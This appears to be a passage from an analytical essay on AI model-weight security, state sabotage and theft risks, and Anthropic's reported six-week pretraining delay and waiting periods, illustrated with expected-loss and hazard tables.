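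The comparison is imperfect because a data centre that survives an attack can only carry on computing, whereas a surviving submarine can destroy the attacker's cities. Resilience therefore discourages attacks by making them futile, and Mueller points out that futility deters only if attacking is expensive. A state might launch a hundred cheap cyberattacks in the hope that one succeeds. Even then, resilience would help, because a project that expects to survive most attacks has less reason to rush.

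A more serious doubt is how long an AI project can wait without falling too far behind. A submarine that stays hidden for a year is about as useful afterwards, but an AI project that loses six months may never catch up if its rival's models are rapidly improving themselves. This is the anonymous critic's central objection to AGI Rideout. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, in which case losing six months would matter much less. AGI Rideout therefore works best if progress is gradual, but the temptation to rush is also weaker in that case.

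### What protection costs

Mueller warns that a country has to pay for most protection in advance, and that protecting only some targets may achieve little because an attacker can attack the others. Companies also lose efficiency when they duplicate equipment or restrict what their researchers can access. The more a company values being first, the less willing it will be to accept these losses.

Security work can also delay a release while leaving less time for testing, so the delay does not always make the release safer. The hypothetical company in the opening section had a nine-month lead and wanted six months to test its model. If it first spends three months securing the model, it can just finish its tests before its rival catches up. If security takes five months, it has to give up two months of testing or be overtaken. If it cuts the testing, it releases the model three months later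 than it would have without any threat of theft, but with two months less testing.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by doing the security work before it trains the model, or by assigning security and testing to different people. But specialists who understand both AI systems and state-level hacking are probably scarce, and a company under commercial pressure may not want to wait for protections its competitors are doing without.

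### When hardening invites an early attack

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may read heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance, and the anonymous critic suggests that Beijing might see AGI Rideout this way. Mueller's point that protection adds little offensive power is more convincing for a missile silo, which protects a weapon the enemy already faces, than for a training site. The rival fears the system that the site might produce, and protection makes that system harder to stop.

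Protection can also encourage an early attack by making a later one less likely to succeed. Suppose a foreign government sees a 30% chance that a project will become a serious danger to it, causing it a loss of 100. It can attack now or wait until it knows whether the project is dangerous. An attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project while it is vulnerable and a 10% chance once it has been hardened. The table shows the government's expected loss from each choice.

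| Kind of attack | Attack now | Wait, if the project stays vulnerable | Wait, if the project hardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage, costing 15 | 27 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Air strike, costing 40 | 52 | 24 | 30 |

In this example, the government does better to wait if the project will stay vulnerable, because it can still attack later if the danger proves real. If the project is about to harden, covert sabotage becomes worthwhile immediately. An air strike is still not worthwhile, because its drawbacks are too great when the danger will probably never appear.

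Israel faced this kind of deadline in 1981, when it bombed the Osirak reactor. Its government said it attacked before the reactor began operating because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

A project that expected such an attack would be under most pressure while its defences were unfinished. It might rush to get results from its model before the attack came, even though it was building the defences so that it could wait. It could reduce this danger by strengthening its defences early, while its models are still too weak to be worth attacking, or by protecting its weights without fortifying its buildings. For example, a limit on outgoing data would not stop a bomb, so it should not make a rival feel that it must attack before the limit is in place.

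### Secrecy and reassurance

Some mutual visibility may be stabilising. A government that can see a rival's project moving carefully has less reason to sabotage it or hurry its own. Security that keeps spies out removes one source of this reassurance. It would also make the "Threat of Sabotage" world from the opening section harder to sustain, because countries can restrain each other's projects only if they know something about them.

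But weak security is a bad way to provide reassurance, because a spy who can confirm that a model is only half-trained may also be able to copy it. Stolen weights could then set off the competition that visibility was supposed to calm. Governments could instead exchange selected information. Amodei mentions American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments explain accidents without exposing their models, though it would not show either government what the other was training.

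Outside inspectors could see more. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its own employees have. These evaluators check safety, and nobody has proposed that they report to the Chinese government. An international version would need inspectors whom both governments trusted, and those inspectors could still leave knowing valuable methods. Limiting them to questions about how much computing power a project uses, or whether people still approve its research, would reveal less.

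### One site or several

Advice on preventing theft conflicts with advice on surviving attacks. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, because each extra copy gives a thief another chance. Mazarr recommends spreading a project across several sites, because a single attack can destroy a project housed in one place.

Suppose each site that holds the weights adds 0.02 a month to the rate of theft, a theft removes half the project's value, and a saboteur destroys one site in each attack. The combined effective hazard from theft and sabotage is then as follows.

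| Rate of sabotage attacks | One site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a month | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 a month | 0.110 | 0.065 |

A single site is safer than four unless attacks are common. A company that worries mainly about spies should therefore concentrate its work at one site, but it might regret this if a war began. An encrypted backup of the weights elsewhere, with the key stored separately, would partly solve this problem, but it could not replace destroyed computers.

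The trade-off is sharper for a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that a congressional commission in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A single project could afford better protection than a dozen companies and would have soldiers to guard it. But foreign governments would know exactly what to attack, and would have good reason to think the United States was trying to dominate. The American government would also find it easier to shut down a project that depended on it for protection, so a company that accepted such help might face less threat of theft but more threat of shutdown.

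### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, the two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Johnson quotes him as saying the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

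The company made other changes at about the same time. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related work. Besides pausing general releases, it had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

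That last step is the most relevant to use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because a developer afraid of theft has most reason to hurry internal research. Anthropic held that research back at a time when it considered its security inadequate for the next generation. But its stated concerns were testing and control of the model, so this does not show how it would respond to a specific warning about spies.

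Anthropic also adopted a trial waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

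### What the delay achieved

A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the six-week training delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. While pretraining is delayed, Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when the training run starts.

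The group expects more from waiting periods.

| Length of wait | Median delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. The 14-day estimate also assumes the rule stays in force throughout a period of rapid AI progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The estimate for the longer wait assumes it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

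Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race with such short leads. He could be right even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only days, because a company can still lose six weeks of sales from its next model. But if Anthropic's research also loses only a few days, the company lost less of its lead than six weeks suggests, and the delay is weaker evidence that it will accept a large competitive loss for security.

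One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. Anthropic had also listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, so misleading investors about its plans could have had legal consequences. Neither point rules out a delay that happened to fit the company's schedule.

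Other critics accept that the delay was real but consider it far too short. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by staying at the front. He agrees with Amodei, however, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, fear of China is a weak reason to train a model before its developer can protect it.

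### Why weak security led to delay

Weak security may make a developer with a finished model want to use it before it is stolen. Before training, there are no weights to steal, so waiting carries no such risk. A developer that finds a weakness at this stage can fix it before training, as Anthropic decided to do.

Waiting still shortens the developer's lead. Suppose a model will exist for six months before release, and the expected number of thefts is 0.05 a month under present security but 0.01 after six weeks of improvements. If the company trains immediately and completes the improvements six weeks after the weights exist, the chance of theft before release is about 11%. If it delays training by six weeks, the chance is about 6%. Even if a theft would end the company's lead completely, the delay is worthwhile only if the lead is longer than about two years. If the present rate of theft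 were 0.2 a month, a lead of about six and a half months would be enough.

A company that cared only about its lead would therefore rarely delay training to improve security, unless it thought theft was very likely. It would have a much stronger reason to delay if it also considered the harm thieves could do with the model, or if a customer, regulator or internal policy required better protection. Anthropic considers that harm under its policy for its most capable models, which may help explain its choice. A less scrupulous company with the same weak security might have started training in November.

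Anthropic also gave alignment as a reason, and may have delayed for that alone. Security work can often continue during a training run, so it is less clear why training had to wait. Perhaps the company thought partly trained weights were already worth stealing, or needed to change the same data centres that would train the model. The case shows that a leading developer can respond to weak security by waiting, but not how much of the six-week delay was due to security.

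The law could make this response more common. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers rules that block training or deployment until safeguards improve, because these reward companies for building safer technology. Under such a rule, a developer with weak security could not start training or deployment, whatever it thought about theft. Lifland prefers limits on computing power, which would slow research directly but would not give companies the same reason to improve their security.

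Waiting periods also depend on good security. During a 14-day wait, a developer has agreed not to use its finished model for capabilities research, while a thief who copies the model can start using it at once. At a theft rate of 0.05 a month, the chance of theft during the wait is about 2%, and at 0.2 a month it is about 9%. A wait of 60 to 90 days raises the chance to 9–14% at the lower rate and 33–45% at the higher one. A developer with weak security would have a strong reason to oppose the longer wait or to end it early, so a government that wants developers to wait for months will also have to help them protect their models from theft.
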